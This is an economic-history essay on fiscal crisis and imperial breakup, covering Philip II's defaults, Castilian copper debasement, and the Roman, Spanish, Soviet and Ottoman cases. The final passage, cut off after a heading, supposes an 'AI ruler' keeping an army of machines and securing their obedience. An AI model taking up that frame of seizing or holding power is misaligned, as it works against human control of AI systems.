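The last row comes from the debt equation behind Ferguson's argument, but with revenue in place of output. Drelichman and Voth preferred revenue because the highest estimate of Castile's output is more than three times the lowest. The debt ratio stays level when the primary surplus, as a share of revenue, equals the ratio multiplied by r − g, the interest rate minus the growth rate of revenue. The ratio that a given surplus can sustain is therefore

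sustainable debt ratio = primary surplus / (r − g) = 0.315 / (0.094 − 0.0337) ≈ 5.2

Philip's debt averaged 5.5 times his revenue, slightly above the sustainable level of 5.2. At that level, interest at 9.4 percent would cost him 49 percent of revenue. His surplus would pay 31.5 points of that, and he would borrow the other 17.5, increasing his debt by about 3.4 percent. His revenue would grow by the same 3.4 percent, so the ratio of debt to revenue would stay level.

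Drelichman and Voth therefore called Philip's defaults liquidity crises rather than signs of insolvency, meaning that he was short of cash but could have repaid his debts in full over time. Excluding debt service, he spent less than his revenue in all but three years. Taxes did not rise at the same time as military spending, so this surplus fell by about a ducat for each extra ducat spent on war.

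### Could he really have paid?

The average obscures two periods, 1566 to 1574 and 1585 to 1596, when Philip owed at least 50% more than he could have sustained on that period's surplus. Only the decade between them looks healthy, and it began with a default that wrote off about 5.5 million ducats and brought a doubling of the sales taxes.

Drelichman and Voth would answer that war is a temporary expense, so a fair test has to average over war and peace. But Castile was at peace for only six months of Philip's 42-year reign. The level of fighting did vary greatly, and his finances recovered quickly when it eased after 1576. The debt ratio implied by their figures rose from about 6.0 in 1565 to 7.4 in 1574, fell to 4.4 by 1584 and was back to about 5.8 in 1596. This looks more like repeated recovery than a steady slide into ruin, but it depended on a peace that Philip did not maintain.

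The match between 5.2 and 5.5 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Drelichman and Voth did not observe the surplus directly. They calculated non-military spending as a remainder, so their total surplus equals debt service minus the growth of the debt, whatever the army cost. The formula therefore mostly restates their finding that debt and revenue both grew by a little over 3 percent a year. That finding is still informative, since historians had believed that debt was growing out of control.

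The result also depends on revenue continuing to grow. If growth had been one percentage point lower, with the same surplus and interest rate, the sustainable ratio would have been about 4.5. With no growth, it would have been about 3.4, far below the actual ratio when Philip died. Revenue had grown partly because of rising prices and American silver, and partly because the Cortes agreed to new taxes.

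Drelichman and Voth quote the historian I. A. A. Thompson, who saw "an unbridgeable gap between unavoidable expenditure and disposable income". Their own table supports him for the war years. After paying interest on juros, Philip had about 2.8 million ducats a year left between 1566 and 1574, but he spent 3.9 million on the army and everything else. From 1585 to 1596 he had 5.7 million a year and spent 7.6 million. Between those periods he had more than he needed for most of a decade, so "unbridgeable" is too strong. Whether the spending was unavoidable depends on whether Philip could have stopped fighting the Dutch.

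Castile's debts were not unusual for a great power. Debt service took 51 percent of its revenue on average, against 43 percent in eighteenth-century Britain and 68 percent in the seventeenth-century Netherlands. In 1801 Britain could sustain a debt of 13.7 times its revenue because its lenders accepted much lower interest than Philip's bankers did.

Drelichman and Voth think Philip's main problem was losing battles. They estimate that if the Armada had succeeded and ended the Dutch war, he would have died owing 39 million ducats instead of 66 million, mostly because he would have spent less on the army. Their estimate assumes that his spending in the Netherlands would have stayed as low as it was during the lull, but he might have needed a large garrison there or started another war.

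Kennedy presented Habsburg Spain as an empire with too many enemies on too many fronts. His argument depends on a growing gap between commitments and resources, so a debt ratio that ended the reign about where it began is evidence against it for those years. But his account runs to 1659, and the evidence from after 1596 fits it better.

### The king against the cities

Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley (2015), in *Philip II against the Cortes and the credit freeze of 1575-1577*, argue that Philip stopped paying his bankers in 1575 to pressure the cities. By the early 1570s juros, the Crown's long-term bonds, were close to their ceiling. In 1574 Philip demanded that the cities triple their fixed tax payment, from about 1.2 million ducats to 3.7 million. When they refused, he sent tax collectors, but by 1577 the sales taxes were yielding only about 2 million. Without the cities' consent, the increase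 could not back new juros.

The default hurt the cities because the Genoese bankers had lent the king money they borrowed from Castilian merchants and savers. They often borrowed it at the trade fairs of Medina del Campo, where merchants settled debts from all over the kingdom. When the king stopped paying the bankers, they stopped paying their own creditors. No fair took place at Medina for three years. Two banks in Seville failed in 1576, and in Segovia forty prominent men went to jail after a bank they partly owned could not pay its debts.

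Meanwhile the king protected the bankers. Courts could not seize their property or force them to pay, although the bankers could still pursue people who owed them money. Andrés de Larrea, a merchant of Burgos, went to jail over a debt of 16,000 ducats while the Genoese banker Nicolao de Grimaldo and his brother owed him 25,000. People like Larrea petitioned the royal council. The cities had welcomed the default, but they began asking the king to settle.

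The bankers and the Crown had agreed on a debt of 15.2 million ducats by the spring of 1577, but Philip did not sign. That summer his secretary wrote in the king's name, "I hold each matter much dependent on the other", meaning the settlement with the bankers and the cities' tax payment. On 29 October the Cortes voted to double that payment, and on 5 December Philip signed the agreement with the bankers. Drelichman and Voth date the tax compromise to 1575, which would make it far less likely that the credit freeze made the cities give in. The 1577 date has better support, because the documents that Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley cite show the king still waiting for the cities in August of that year.

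These documents show that by 1577 Philip was using the bankers' settlement to get the tax, but not that he had planned this in 1575. Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley think he had to hide his purpose for the plan to work, which would explain why no record of such a plan survives but also makes their claim hard to test. Philip may instead have stopped paying because he had run out of money, and only later seen that the crisis was hurting the cities.

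In their 2014 article, Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley denied that the crises were liquidity crises. The disagreement is partly about words, because a king who could eventually pay but was not allowed to sell more bonds was short of cash. The two sides also explain the shortage differently. Drelichman and Voth emphasise expensive wars and poor silver receipts, while Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley emphasise the limit that the cities set on the king's long-term debt. Both causes operated in 1575, since the wars had pushed his long-term debt up to that limit.

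A stronger disagreement concerns the bankers' losses. In an earlier paper, Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley compared the settlements to a normal exchange of old bonds for new ones at a lower rate. Drelichman and Voth replied that lenders without security lost about half their money, a loss that is hard to reconcile with a voluntary exchange. Drelichman and Voth (2015) also complained, in *Duplication without Constraints*, that Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley had repeated earlier findings without credit. Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley (2016) called this account inaccurate in *Response to 'Duplications' by Drelichman and Voth*.

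### Why bankers kept lending

According to Drelichman and Voth, Philip borrowed mostly from the same groups of bankers before and after his 1575 default. The Genoese provided 67 percent of the loans before it and 64 percent after it, while the share of German bankers, supposedly ruined in 1557, rose from 4 to 11 percent. Bankers who had lent recently provided 91 percent of the money in the seven years before the default and 89 percent in the seven years after it. These figures don't fit the French historian Fernand Braudel's view that Philip could keep borrowing because each default ruined one group of bankers and another took its place. However, the contracts start only in 1566, too late to show how many lenders gave up after 1557 and 1560.

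Lending was profitable on average, as their earlier study of the bankers' returns had found. But profits don't explain why the king paid. No court could force him to, and if he could always find a new lender, he had no reason to repay the old one.

The economist James Conklin argued in 1998 that the Genoese could punish Philip II for defaulting. In his account, they stopped moving money to Flanders after the default, the army there mutinied and sacked Antwerp, and Philip had to settle. Drelichman and Voth replied that money continued to flow. The Fuggers and some Spanish bankers transferred 2.1 million ducats in two years, and the Crown shipped another 400,000 in coin. Together this came to 1.25 million a year, more than the average of 1.1 million in the four years before the default, though about a fifth less than in 1574 and 1575, when the war was most intense.

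They also calculated that the king had sent more than twice what the mutineers were owed in August 1576. That seems too high, because the Spanish veterans collected 1.2 million florins the next April. This was probably at least 400,000 escudos, and the king had set aside 300,000 for mutineers. A shortage of money probably contributed to the mutiny, but the Genoese could not cut off the army's money completely, so their refusal to move funds put less pressure on the king than Conklin believed.

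Drelichman and Voth's own explanation is that the Genoese acted together. Of the 63 families that lent to the king, 27 belonged to a network linked by joint loans, and those 27 provided 72 percent of the money. The Spinola family lent jointly with 16 others. Bankers held each other's security and collected each other's debts, so anyone who made a private deal with the king risked losing money to the rest. Families did not need partners to raise large sums, because loans from a single family were on average slightly larger than joint ones.

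Outsiders such as the Fuggers had reason not to lend to the king in 1576 while the Genoese refused. He borrowed about 2.5 million ducats in an average year, more than the Fuggers could supply for long, so he would eventually have had to settle with the Genoese. He would then no longer have needed the Fuggers and could have defaulted on them. Hans Fugger wrote to his brother in September 1576 that if they lent more, the Spaniards would "suck us dry" and then treat them like the Genoese. The Fuggers went on transferring money but made no new loan until 1580.

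In 1576 and 1596, royal officials tried to split the bankers by offering large lenders better terms on their old debts in exchange for new loans, but nobody accepted. Hans Fugger's letter is good evidence of his own reasoning, but no similar letter explains why the Genoese stayed united. Many of the families had intermarried, so family ties may have mattered as much as the fear of losing money.

The Genoese could also pass on some of the risk. They sold juros and the king's payment orders to savers, and after the default they made their own creditors wait. Because they had lent other people's money, they could survive losses that would have ruined them if the money had been their own.

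### The later suspensions

Philip III defaulted in 1607 and Philip IV in 1627, 1647, 1652 and 1662. Some lists add 1660. As before, the Crown usually stopped payments on short-term loans and then replaced them with juros. No one has published accounts for these reigns as detailed as Drelichman and Voth's for Philip II, so nobody can calculate a comparable debt ratio. Still, Philip IV was probably closer to real insolvency than Philip II had been.

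Revenue could no longer grow as it had. A plague killed perhaps half a million people in Castile around 1600, and the Crown's income from American silver shrank during the first half of the seventeenth century. In 1628 a Dutch admiral captured a whole silver fleet off Cuba. Under Philip IV, Spain also resumed war with the Dutch in 1621 and entered open war with France in 1635.

From the 1630s the Crown regularly withheld part of the interest on juros, often half. Philip II had protected these bonds through all four of his defaults, and had offered them to bankers as a safe asset when he could not pay in cash. A banker who received juros in 1647 knew that the Crown might not pay the interest. The Crown also seized silver that private merchants had shipped from America and paid them in juros or copper coins, which encouraged smuggling.

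The default of 1627 also weakened the Genoese. Philip IV's chief minister, the Count-Duke of Olivares, had found other lenders among Portuguese merchants, many of them from families of Jewish converts. A king who could borrow elsewhere had less reason to treat his old lenders well. The Portuguese took over much of the business, though some Genoese continued to lend, so Braudel's picture of one group of bankers replacing another fits 1627 much better than 1575.

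### Copper money

Castilians made small payments in vellón, coins of copper mixed with a little silver. Around 1599 Philip III's government removed the silver. In 1602 it halved the coins' weight, so that a mark of copper (230 grams) made coins worth 280 maravedís instead of 140. The maravedí was the smallest unit of account, with 34 to the silver real. In 1603 the government called in older coins and stamped them with twice their previous value. Owners got back the face value they had handed in, and the Crown kept the other half of the coins. The Crown needed no new metal, so nearly the whole gain was seigniorage.

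Akira Motomura's *The Best and Worst of Currencies* (1994) explains why the Crown debased its copper but not its silver. Foreigners used Spanish silver coins and could have switched to others, so a debasement would have driven them away. Castilians had no alternative to copper vellón for buying bread. The Crown acted like a monopolist who charges more to customers who can't leave.

Philip III promised the Cortes in 1608 to strike no more vellón for twenty years, but minting resumed in 1617. It was heaviest between 1621 and 1626, after war with the Dutch resumed. By a common estimate, the Crown made about 13 million ducats from it in those years. That was roughly 2 million a year, more than the Crown usually received from American silver at the time.

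François Velde and Warren Weber, in *Fiat Money in 17th Century Castile* (2000), treat vellón as an early case of money whose value did not depend on its metal. At first the new copper drove silver out of everyday use without raising prices much, because it replaced silver coins that people hoarded or sent abroad. Once most of the silver was gone, additional copper raised prices. The premium on silver, the extra copper money people paid to get silver coins, also grew. The legal exchange rate was one for one, but by the mid-1620s the premium was around 50 percent, so 100 ducats in silver cost 150 in copper.

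The Crown paid this premium itself, because Castilians paid their taxes in copper while bankers and soldiers abroad wanted silver. At a premium of 50 percent, 10 million ducats of copper revenue bought only 6.7 million in silver. A ruler who issued more copper to pay for the war therefore made every later payment abroad more expensive. Roman emperors had also collected taxes in their own debased coins, but they had paid their soldiers in those coins too.

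In 1626 the government stopped minting vellón, and in August 1628 it halved the face value of the existing coins. Someone with 100 ducats in copper now had 50, and the Crown paid no compensation. The premium dropped sharply. Taxes fixed in maravedís stayed the same, so taxpayers had to hand over twice as many coins.

The cut also let the Crown raise face values again. In 1636 and 1641 it called in coins and restamped them at two or three times their value to pay for the wars with France and, after 1640, with the Catalan and Portuguese rebels. The premium rose well above 100 percent. In September 1642 the government cut some coins to a sixth of their face value. It raised values again in 1651 and lowered them the following year.

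The repeated changes probably did more damage than the inflation. A merchant who sold cloth on credit could not know whether the copper he received six months later would buy the same amount, half as much or twice as much. After 1628 people also had reason to spend copper quickly whenever they expected a cut in its value, which pushed up prices and the premium before the government acted. In 1664, a year before Philip IV died, the government halved the value of the copper coins again.

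## How an empty treasury leads to the loss of provinces

Philip IV's restamped copper coins helped pay for wars against rebellions in Catalonia and Portugal, which began in 1640. He recovered Catalonia but lost Portugal, although he paid for both wars from the same treasury. A shortage of money makes provinces harder to hold, but it does not determine which ones leave or whether they come back.

### A loop of lost taxes

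An unpaid army shrinks, or lives off the farmers it should be protecting. Raiders, rebels or a neighbouring king can then seize a province or ruin its harvests, and its taxes stop. The government now has less revenue, so it cuts the army again, and the next province is easier to take.

In the Roman empire a conqueror could redirect taxes quickly. The historian Peter Heather, in book extracts printed in Energy Skeptic's *Book Review*, writes that communities largely governed themselves as long as the agreed taxes reached the centre. After a conquest, the same local councillors could collect the same taxes and hand them to the conqueror.

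How far the loop runs depends on how much revenue each round of losses costs in the next. If L is the first loss of yearly revenue, and each unit lost leads to a further loss of g, then for g below 1

total loss = L × (1 + g + g² + …) = L / (1 − g)

and

g = s × v

Here s is the share of any lost revenue that the government takes out of the army's budget, and v is the yearly revenue that enemies capture for each unit cut from that budget. Suppose an empire that collects 100 loses a province that paid 10. If s is 0.8 and v is 0.5, then g = sv = 0.4 and the empire loses about 17 in total. If v is 1, it loses 50. If v is 1.5, each loss is larger than the one before, and the empire loses everything unless something changes.

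The loop can be interrupted in several places. A government can lower s by borrowing, debasing the coinage or taxing other provinces harder, which maintains the army's budget for as long as lenders, sellers or taxpayers tolerate it. A sea or a mountain range lowers v, as do local people who defend themselves at their own expense. Giving up a province that costs more than it pays leaves more money for the rest. A government can also retake a province before its new ruler is secure.

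An invasion can start the loop as easily as a bad budget can. If a province falls before the money runs out, the fiscal squeeze is partly a result of the breakup.

### Gaul and Palmyra, 260–274

Roman emperors had been debasing their silver coins for decades when the Persians captured Valerian in 260, leaving his son Gallienus to rule alone. That year the general Postumus defeated a band of raiders near the Rhine and shared their plunder among his men. According to later accounts, one of Gallienus's officials in Cologne demanded the plunder. The soldiers besieged the city, killed Gallienus's son and made Postumus emperor. He soon held Gaul, Britain and Spain.

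In the east, Odaenathus, ruler of the Syrian caravan city of Palmyra, drove the Persians back and governed in Gallienus's name. After Odaenathus was murdered in 267, his widow Zenobia took over, and in 270 her troops occupied Egypt, a rich province that helped to feed Rome.

The finances of these years fit the loop, at least at first. According to *Monetary system*, constant war had drained the budget for more than thirty years, while the loss of provinces to invaders and usurpers cut tax income. The silver coinage was already failing in the 250s, before either state existed, and was at its worst after Gallienus lost the west. The shortage of money therefore began before the breakup, which then made it worse.

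Aurelian reunited the Roman empire while paying for his wars with coins that were nearly all copper. He recovered Egypt and Palmyra in 272, put down a second Palmyrene revolt in 273 and took back Gaul in 274, and he reformed the coinage only afterwards. If an empty treasury reliably led to the loss of provinces, the emperor in Rome should have been close to losing everything by 270.

He probably succeeded mainly because the large Danube army stayed loyal to the emperor in Rome. The breakaway governments had also taken over defense costs along with taxes. Postumus paid the Rhine legions and Odaenathus fought the Persians, so the emperor in Rome had less to defend.

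The Gallic emperors also had money troubles. Postumus maintained the silver content of his coins until 268, but his successors Victorinus and Tetricus debased theirs as far as the emperors in Rome had. Spain went back to Rome soon after Postumus died. Neither breakaway state had a strong foreign ally. The Gallic rulers used Roman titles and officials, so their leading subjects had little to fear from reunion. After defeating Tetricus, Aurelian made him a governor in southern Italy.

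No accounts survive from either state, and most of the narratives date from a century or more later. Nobody knows how Aurelian paid for his campaigns, though plunder from Palmyra may have helped.

### Africa's taxes and the western army

The western empire still had a sound gold coinage when it broke up in the fifth century. Archaeologists who collected and dated pottery from ploughed fields found that farming in most regions peaked in the fourth century, according to *Why Did Rome Fall?*, a History News Network essay that sets out Heather's argument. The old explanation, that a ruined economy had left the empire unable to defend itself, no longer fits the evidence.

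In *The Fall of Rome*, a published dialogue, Ward-Perkins and Heather (2005) both blame violent invasion. Heather adds that the empire had little money to spare when the invaders came. Persia had been a great power since the third century, and about a third of the Roman army always had to face it. To pay for the larger army this required, emperors had already raised most of the extra revenue that farming could supply.

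The Huns then drove other peoples into Roman territory, mainly in 376–380 and 405–408. By 440 the newcomers had merged into two large groups, the Visigoths in southern Gaul and the Vandals in North Africa. Each combined three groups with more than 10,000 warriors apiece. Heather describes a vicious circle in which battles used up the western armies, while warfare and forced grants of territory reduced the taxes that paid for those armies.

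No total survives for western Roman revenue, so historians rely on tax laws. In 413, after the Goths had marched through Italy, the government cut taxes by four fifths for five years in much of the centre and south. In 418 it cut the taxes of Campania, the region around Naples, to a ninth of the old rate. In a passage quoted on the blog Chicago Boyz, Ward-Perkins argues that the chaos of those years must have caused a sudden fall in revenue and therefore in military strength.

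The army figures come from the *Notitia Dignitatum*, an official register of posts and regiments. For around 420, it lists 181 regiments in the western field army, the mobile force that fought major campaigns. Heather counts 97 of them as new since 395, which implies that nearly half of the 160 or so regiments of 395 had disappeared. The government replaced some of the losses by promoting 62 regiments of frontier troops. Without them the field army had 119 regiments, about a quarter fewer than in 395, and each promotion weakened a frontier.

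The Vandals took Carthage in 439. The surrounding region, in modern Tunisia and eastern Algeria, had supplied the city of Rome with grain and oil. According to *Settlement and Taxes* (2013), the huge organisation that sent these supplies collapsed, but the farmland and most of the skilled people remained, and the Vandals had to work out their own tax system.

A treaty of 442 returned the poorer western part of Roman Africa to the emperor Valentinian III. In 445 he issued a law cutting the taxes of two damaged provinces there, Numidia and Mauretania Sitifensis, to an eighth of their old level. Heather calculates from this law that the treasury lost 106,200 solidi a year. An infantryman cost about 6 solidi a year, so the lost money would have paid for nearly 18,000 infantrymen or about 10,000 cavalry. Losing the rich provinces around Carthage must have cost the treasury more.

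Valentinian had also introduced a sales tax of about 4 percent. When he announced it, he admitted that he could not feed and clothe his existing soldiers, let alone new recruits.

Eastern and western emperors tried to break the loop by retaking Africa. A fleet from Constantinople reached Sicily in 441, but went home when the Huns attacked the Balkans. The western emperor Majorian lost his ships in a Spanish harbour in 460. In 468 the eastern emperor Leo sent a fleet of about a thousand ships, which the Vandals burned. Ancient writers put its cost at 64,000 pounds of gold or more, enough to cover the shortfall from Numidia and Mauretania for 43 years.

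Heather thinks a victory in 468 could have kept the western empire going for some time. A reviewer in *The Long View* objects that officials in Ravenna, the western capital, would have stolen the money or wasted it on another war. This objection has some merit, because recovered taxes would have helped only if they reached the soldiers. By 476 the barbarian troops in Italy were demanding a third of the land instead of pay. When the government refused, they made their officer Odoacer king.

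*Rome's Fall and Europe's Rise* (2007), a review article, criticizes Heather for leaving no room for existing weaknesses within the empire, or for emperors who willingly took part in the changes. The first criticism is more relevant to Africa. The Vandals crossed from Spain in 429, just after the Roman commander in Africa had been fighting his own government, and in 432 the same commander fought a rival general in Italy. The western empire was using up soldiers it could not spare in civil wars.

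The second complaint draws on the historian Walter Goffart, who argued that emperors settled barbarian groups by giving them a share of local taxes in return for military service. If so, the government lost revenue but also had fewer soldiers to pay, so its net loss was smaller than the lost taxes. Goffart's account may fit the Visigoths, whom the government settled in Aquitaine in 418, but it doesn't fit the Vandals, who seized Carthage in breach of a treaty.

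The regiment figures are less exact than they look, because clerks updated the *Notitia* unevenly and the listed regiments may have been far below strength. But the tax laws, which are independent evidence, also show a government losing the means to pay its army.

The eastern empire had the same institutions and survived. Ward-Perkins attributes its survival mainly to luck with geography. A narrow strip of sea separated its richest provinces, in Asia Minor and the Near East, from the invaders in the Balkans. In the loop, v was low in the east because an army could lose badly in the Balkans without losing the taxes that would pay for its replacement. But the Vandals had crossed a strip of sea to reach Africa, so water protected taxes only where a fleet controlled it.

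### War taxes in the Netherlands and Portugal

The loop worked differently in Spain, because outlying territories sent little to the Crown. Karaman and Pamuk (2010), in *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective, 1500–1914*, point out that large states raised most of their money from a core region, which in Spain was Castile. Losing a rebellious province therefore reduced the king's revenue only a little, and he ran short mainly because of what he spent trying to keep it.

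The Duke of Alba, who governed the Netherlands for Philip II, tried to make the provinces pay for their own garrison. In 1569 he asked for a single tax of 1 percent on all property and permanent taxes of 5 percent on sales of land and 10 percent on sales of other goods. The provinces agreed to the single tax and bought off the other two with a fixed payment for two years. When that arrangement ran out in 1571, Alba ordered officials to collect the sales tax without the provinces' consent, and shopkeepers closed their shops. In April 1572 exiled rebels seized the port of Brill, and over the following months most of the towns of Holland joined them.

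The tax cannot have started the revolt, which had already begun with religious riots and noble protests in 1566. Few people ever paid it, but it turned many non-Calvinist merchants and town councils against the government. The Dutch later paid much heavier taxes to their own republic, which Karaman and Pamuk count among the European states with the highest revenue per head. People in Holland therefore seem to have objected more to a foreign governor taxing them without consent than to the amount.

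Unpaid soldiers did more damage than the tax. On 8 November 1576, four days after mutineers sacked Antwerp, the loyal provinces allied with the rebels to drive the foreign troops out. Richer silver fleets and a settlement with his bankers later let Philip send more money, and between 1579 and 1585 his commander, the Duke of Parma, won back most of the south, including Antwerp. Philip then used Parma's army against England and France, which gave the northern provinces time to organise. Spain's control of the provinces followed its ability to pay its army fairly closely, although Dutch rivers and English help also protected the north.

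Portugal's case is clearer in one way, because the Portuguese objected to paying for other people's wars. When Philip II became Portugal's king in 1580, he promised to leave its laws, offices and taxes in Portuguese hands. Spain's enemies became Portugal's too, and in 1630 the Dutch seized the sugar region of Pernambuco in Brazil. By then Philip IV's minister Olivares had proposed the Union of Arms, a common reserve of 140,000 soldiers, of which Portugal was to supply 16,000. New taxes led to riots in Évora and other southern towns in 1637.

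Catalonia rebelled in the spring of 1640, after royal troops had lived off its villages during the war with France. Olivares ordered Portuguese nobles to join the army against the Catalans. On 1 December a group of them, choosing a time when Spain's troops were elsewhere, seized the palace in Lisbon and made the Duke of Braganza king.

Philip IV had too few soldiers for both rebellions and dealt with Catalonia first. Barcelona surrendered in October 1652, the year the Crown defaulted again. He could retake it because France, the Catalans' protector, was fighting a civil war. By the time Spain made peace with France in 1659 and turned to Portugal, the Braganza family had ruled there for nearly nineteen years and was about to gain an English alliance. Spanish armies lost the decisive battles in 1663 and 1665. Philip could not fight everywhere at once because he lacked money, but he lost Portugal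 and kept Catalonia because of the order in which he fought and his enemies' allies.

### The Soviet Union, 1985–1991

In *The Soviet Collapse*, Yegor Gaidar, an economist who led the Russian government's reforms in 1992, compares Spain's American silver with the Soviet Union's oil. He says that Spain lost all its European possessions outside the Pyrenees without losing a land battle for fifty years. This is wrong, since France destroyed a Spanish army at Rocroi in 1643, and Spain kept Naples, Milan and the southern Netherlands until the eighteenth century. His account of Soviet finances does not depend on the comparison and deserves more attention.

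Soviet farms could not feed the growing cities. The state's grain purchases stayed at about 65 million tonnes a year from the 1960s to the late 1980s, while the urban population grew by 80 million. Few foreigners wanted Soviet machinery, so the government paid for imported grain with oil. In September 1985 Saudi Arabia stopped supporting the oil price and began raising output. Gaidar estimates that the Soviet Union lost about $20 billion a year as a result.

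In his account, the leadership could have charged its eastern European allies hard currency for oil, but that would have broken up the Soviet bloc. It could have stopped importing food, but that would have meant wartime rationing. It could have cut the arms industry, but that would have ruined whole cities. The arms burden that Kennedy blamed was, in this account, a cost that nobody dared to cut. The government borrowed abroad instead. In 1989 it tried to assemble 300 banks for a large loan, but only five agreed to take part.

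Only foreign governments could now lend the Soviet Union enough money, and Gaidar argues that this ruled out force. Soviet leaders hoped for $100 billion, which they would not get if they crushed demonstrators in Warsaw. When Soviet troops moved against the Baltic republics in January 1991, he says, Western governments made clear that violence would end any chance of loans. In November the state's foreign trade bank reported that it had no money left.

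At home, the central government was losing tax revenue. From the autumn of 1990 the republics, following Russia's lead, withheld the local proceeds of the turnover tax, a sales tax that had supplied much of the central budget. In December Russia's parliament cut its contribution to the 1991 budget by more than 100 billion roubles, to about 23 billion. The central government printed money to cover the gap. Because the government controlled prices, official inflation in 1990 was only about 5 percent, and the extra money mainly caused shortages and queues in the shops.

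Shortages gave each Soviet republic a reason to keep its goods at home, which made shortages worse elsewhere. After August 1991, fifteen republican central banks shared one currency. If a republic with a tenth of the economy created 10 billion roubles of credit, it got all the goods the money bought, while its own people bore only about a tenth of the resulting loss in the rouble's value, so every republic had a reason to issue too much. According to the encyclopaedia article *Yeltsin–Gaidar government reforms*, only eight of the fifteen accepted joint responsibility for the foreign debt that October.

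The Soviet case therefore lacks the first step of the loop. The government still had an army of more than three million men and could print the roubles to pay them. The republics stopped paying taxes because their elected parliaments claimed the right to keep the revenue, and because they did not expect the army to stop them.

Gaidar's critics put these political changes first, and the dates partly support them. Estonia declared its laws superior to Soviet law in November 1988, before the banks refused to lend. In December Gorbachev told the United Nations that every country should be free to choose its own system, and announced that he would withdraw troops from eastern Europe. He may have ruled out force partly because he disliked it. Engelsberg Ideas' *The swift death of Gorbachev's USSR* describes Russia itself as his greatest challenge, because its elected assembly claimed sovereignty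 and economic independence from the centre. Russia's wish to leave would have endangered the Soviet Union whatever the price of oil.

The breakup also caused some of the economic damage. Shleifer and Vishny (1991) list the collapse of trade with eastern Europe after its liberation among the usual explanations for the Soviet decline, alongside strikes and trouble in the oil industry. Gaidar had a personal stake, since many Russians blamed reformers like him for the collapse, and he wrote his book partly to answer them. Still, he quotes Soviet officials who warned of collapse at the time, and his evidence that the government was desperate for foreign money is strong.

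The fiscal squeeze probably explains why the Soviet Union collapsed so quickly and why Gorbachev had so little to offer the republics. It explains less well why the country split along the borders of its fifteen republics. Russia defaulted in 1998 after years of paying wages late, including soldiers' wages, yet no region left it for good. Even Chechnya, which had been governing itself, came back under Russian control after a new war that began in 1999.

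### The Ottoman debasement of 1585–86

The Ottoman sultan cut the silver in his main coin, the akçe, by 44 percent and kept his empire. *The Price Revolution in the Ottoman Empire Reconsidered* (Pamuk 2001) reports that his mints struck 450 akçes from 100 dirhams of silver (about 307 grams) before 1585 and 800 afterwards. Pamuk's index of consumer prices in Istanbul, built from the account books of soup kitchens and the palace, nearly doubled between 1585 and 1588. Prices would have had to rise 78 percent to match the loss of silver, so they followed the metal much more quickly than they had in Rome. They then fell by almost a third in 1589 and moved up and down for decades.

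Pfeiffer-Tas and Schindel (2013) studied a hoard of coins buried in the early seventeenth century and found that the mints had made akçes lighter but did not lower their fineness until at least the 1610s. They take this as a challenge to the view that debasement caused much of the period's trouble. But a lighter coin with the same face value contains less silver, so the sultan gained just as he would have by lowering the fineness.

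An earlier historian, Ömer Lütfi Barkan, had blamed the sultan's money troubles on inflation imported from Europe, which reduced the value of fixed taxes. Pamuk found errors in Barkan's price index and a smaller rise in prices before 1585, and he blames war instead. Austrian musketeers had made the old cavalry ineffective, and the sultan expanded the janissaries, his standing infantry, from 13,000 in the 1550s to 38,000 around 1600. A war with Persia that began in 1578 left him short of silver to pay them.

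In 1589 Ottoman soldiers who had received debased coins marched on the palace and demanded the head of the governor they held responsible, and the sultan gave in. The empire still conquered Crete in 1669 and lasted until 1922, though Reed, in a popular essay, cites this revolt and the later debasements as a reason it no longer exists.

The sultans survived partly by letting others keep part of the taxes. Instead of expanding their own staff, they sold tax farmers the right to collect taxes, and local notables increasingly did the collecting. Karaman and Pamuk cite estimates that the central treasury's share of what taxpayers paid fell from 46 percent in 1527–28 to 25 percent in 1661–62. In the eighteenth century the notables also kept order and brought their own armed men to the sultan's wars.

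Such men could have become independent rulers, and a few nearly did. But most depended on the sultan's tax contracts for their income, and he encouraged rival families to compete for them. He also bought off rebels such as Deli Hasan, who led an army in Anatolia until the sultan made him a governor in the Balkans in 1603. Provinces therefore stayed in the empire even though they sent little money to Istanbul.

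This bargain became dangerous when the empire's neighbours grew stronger. Ottoman central revenue, measured in silver, was barely higher in the 1780s than in the 1560s, while Austria's and Russia's had risen sharply. The Ottoman army had 120,000 men in 1780, against 253,000 for Austria and 408,000 for Russia. Russia and Austria won most of the wars that followed. Between 1808 and 1839 the Ottoman silver coin lost more than 80 percent of its silver, far more than in the debasement of 1585. In those same years Greece became independent and Serbia largely so.

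Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the janissaries in 1826, and he and his successors took back control of much of the tax collection. Karaman and Pamuk calculate that revenue measured in silver rose more than fifteenfold between the 1780s and the First World War, though this exaggerates the gain because silver lost much of its value after 1870. They still think the increase helped hold the empire together until the war, although the Ottomans stopped paying their foreign debts in 1876 and lost much of the Balkans two years later.

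The Ottoman record is evidence against a simple link between debasement and breakup, but it supports a link between low revenue and lost territory. Over two centuries, the empire lost land mainly where it faced states that could raise more money and more soldiers.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

An empire can lose provinces without running out of money. Britain gave up thirteen American colonies in 1783 while investors were still buying its bonds, although the dispute began over taxes to pay for British troops there. A shortage of money also does not always break up an empire. Aurelian reunited the Roman Empire while paying in copper coins, and Philip IV of Spain recovered Barcelona in the same year that he defaulted on his debts.

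A cause can matter without being necessary or sufficient. The philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) used the example of a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit could not have done so without something flammable nearby, and a dropped cigarette could have started a similar fire. But with everything else in the house as it was, there would have been no fire without the short circuit. Heather's claim about Africa is of this kind, since he thinks the western empire would have lasted longer if it had kept or recovered the tax revenue from there.

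The other conditions in these cases were mostly political and geographical. An empire lost a province for good when someone else could collect its taxes and the empire could not, or would not, retake it. Both conditions held for the Vandal kings, the Dutch States General, the Braganzas and the Soviet republics. Postumus and his successors could also collect taxes, but they had neither a sea nor an ally to keep Aurelian out. Most Ottoman notables could collect taxes too, but they earned more by staying in the empire.

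Historians chose most of these empires for study because they broke up or came close to it, so the cases can't show how often a fiscal squeeze leads to breakup. We also can't test whether the western Roman Empire would have survived if it had recovered Africa's taxes. The order of events gives some idea of how much money mattered. It probably mattered most in the western empire, where losses of taxes and regiments followed each other for decades, and less in the Soviet Union, where some republics were claiming independence before the government ran out of credit.

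## What it would cost an AI ruler to keep an army of machines

Roman and Spanish rulers paid soldiers for both force and obedience, and could lose both when the money ran out. Machines draw no wages, which could spare an AI ruler one of the largest costs in an empire's budget, but it would still have to build, power and repair them and replace those the enemy destroyed. It would also need a way to know that they would obey its orders.

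### Rulers who need nobody

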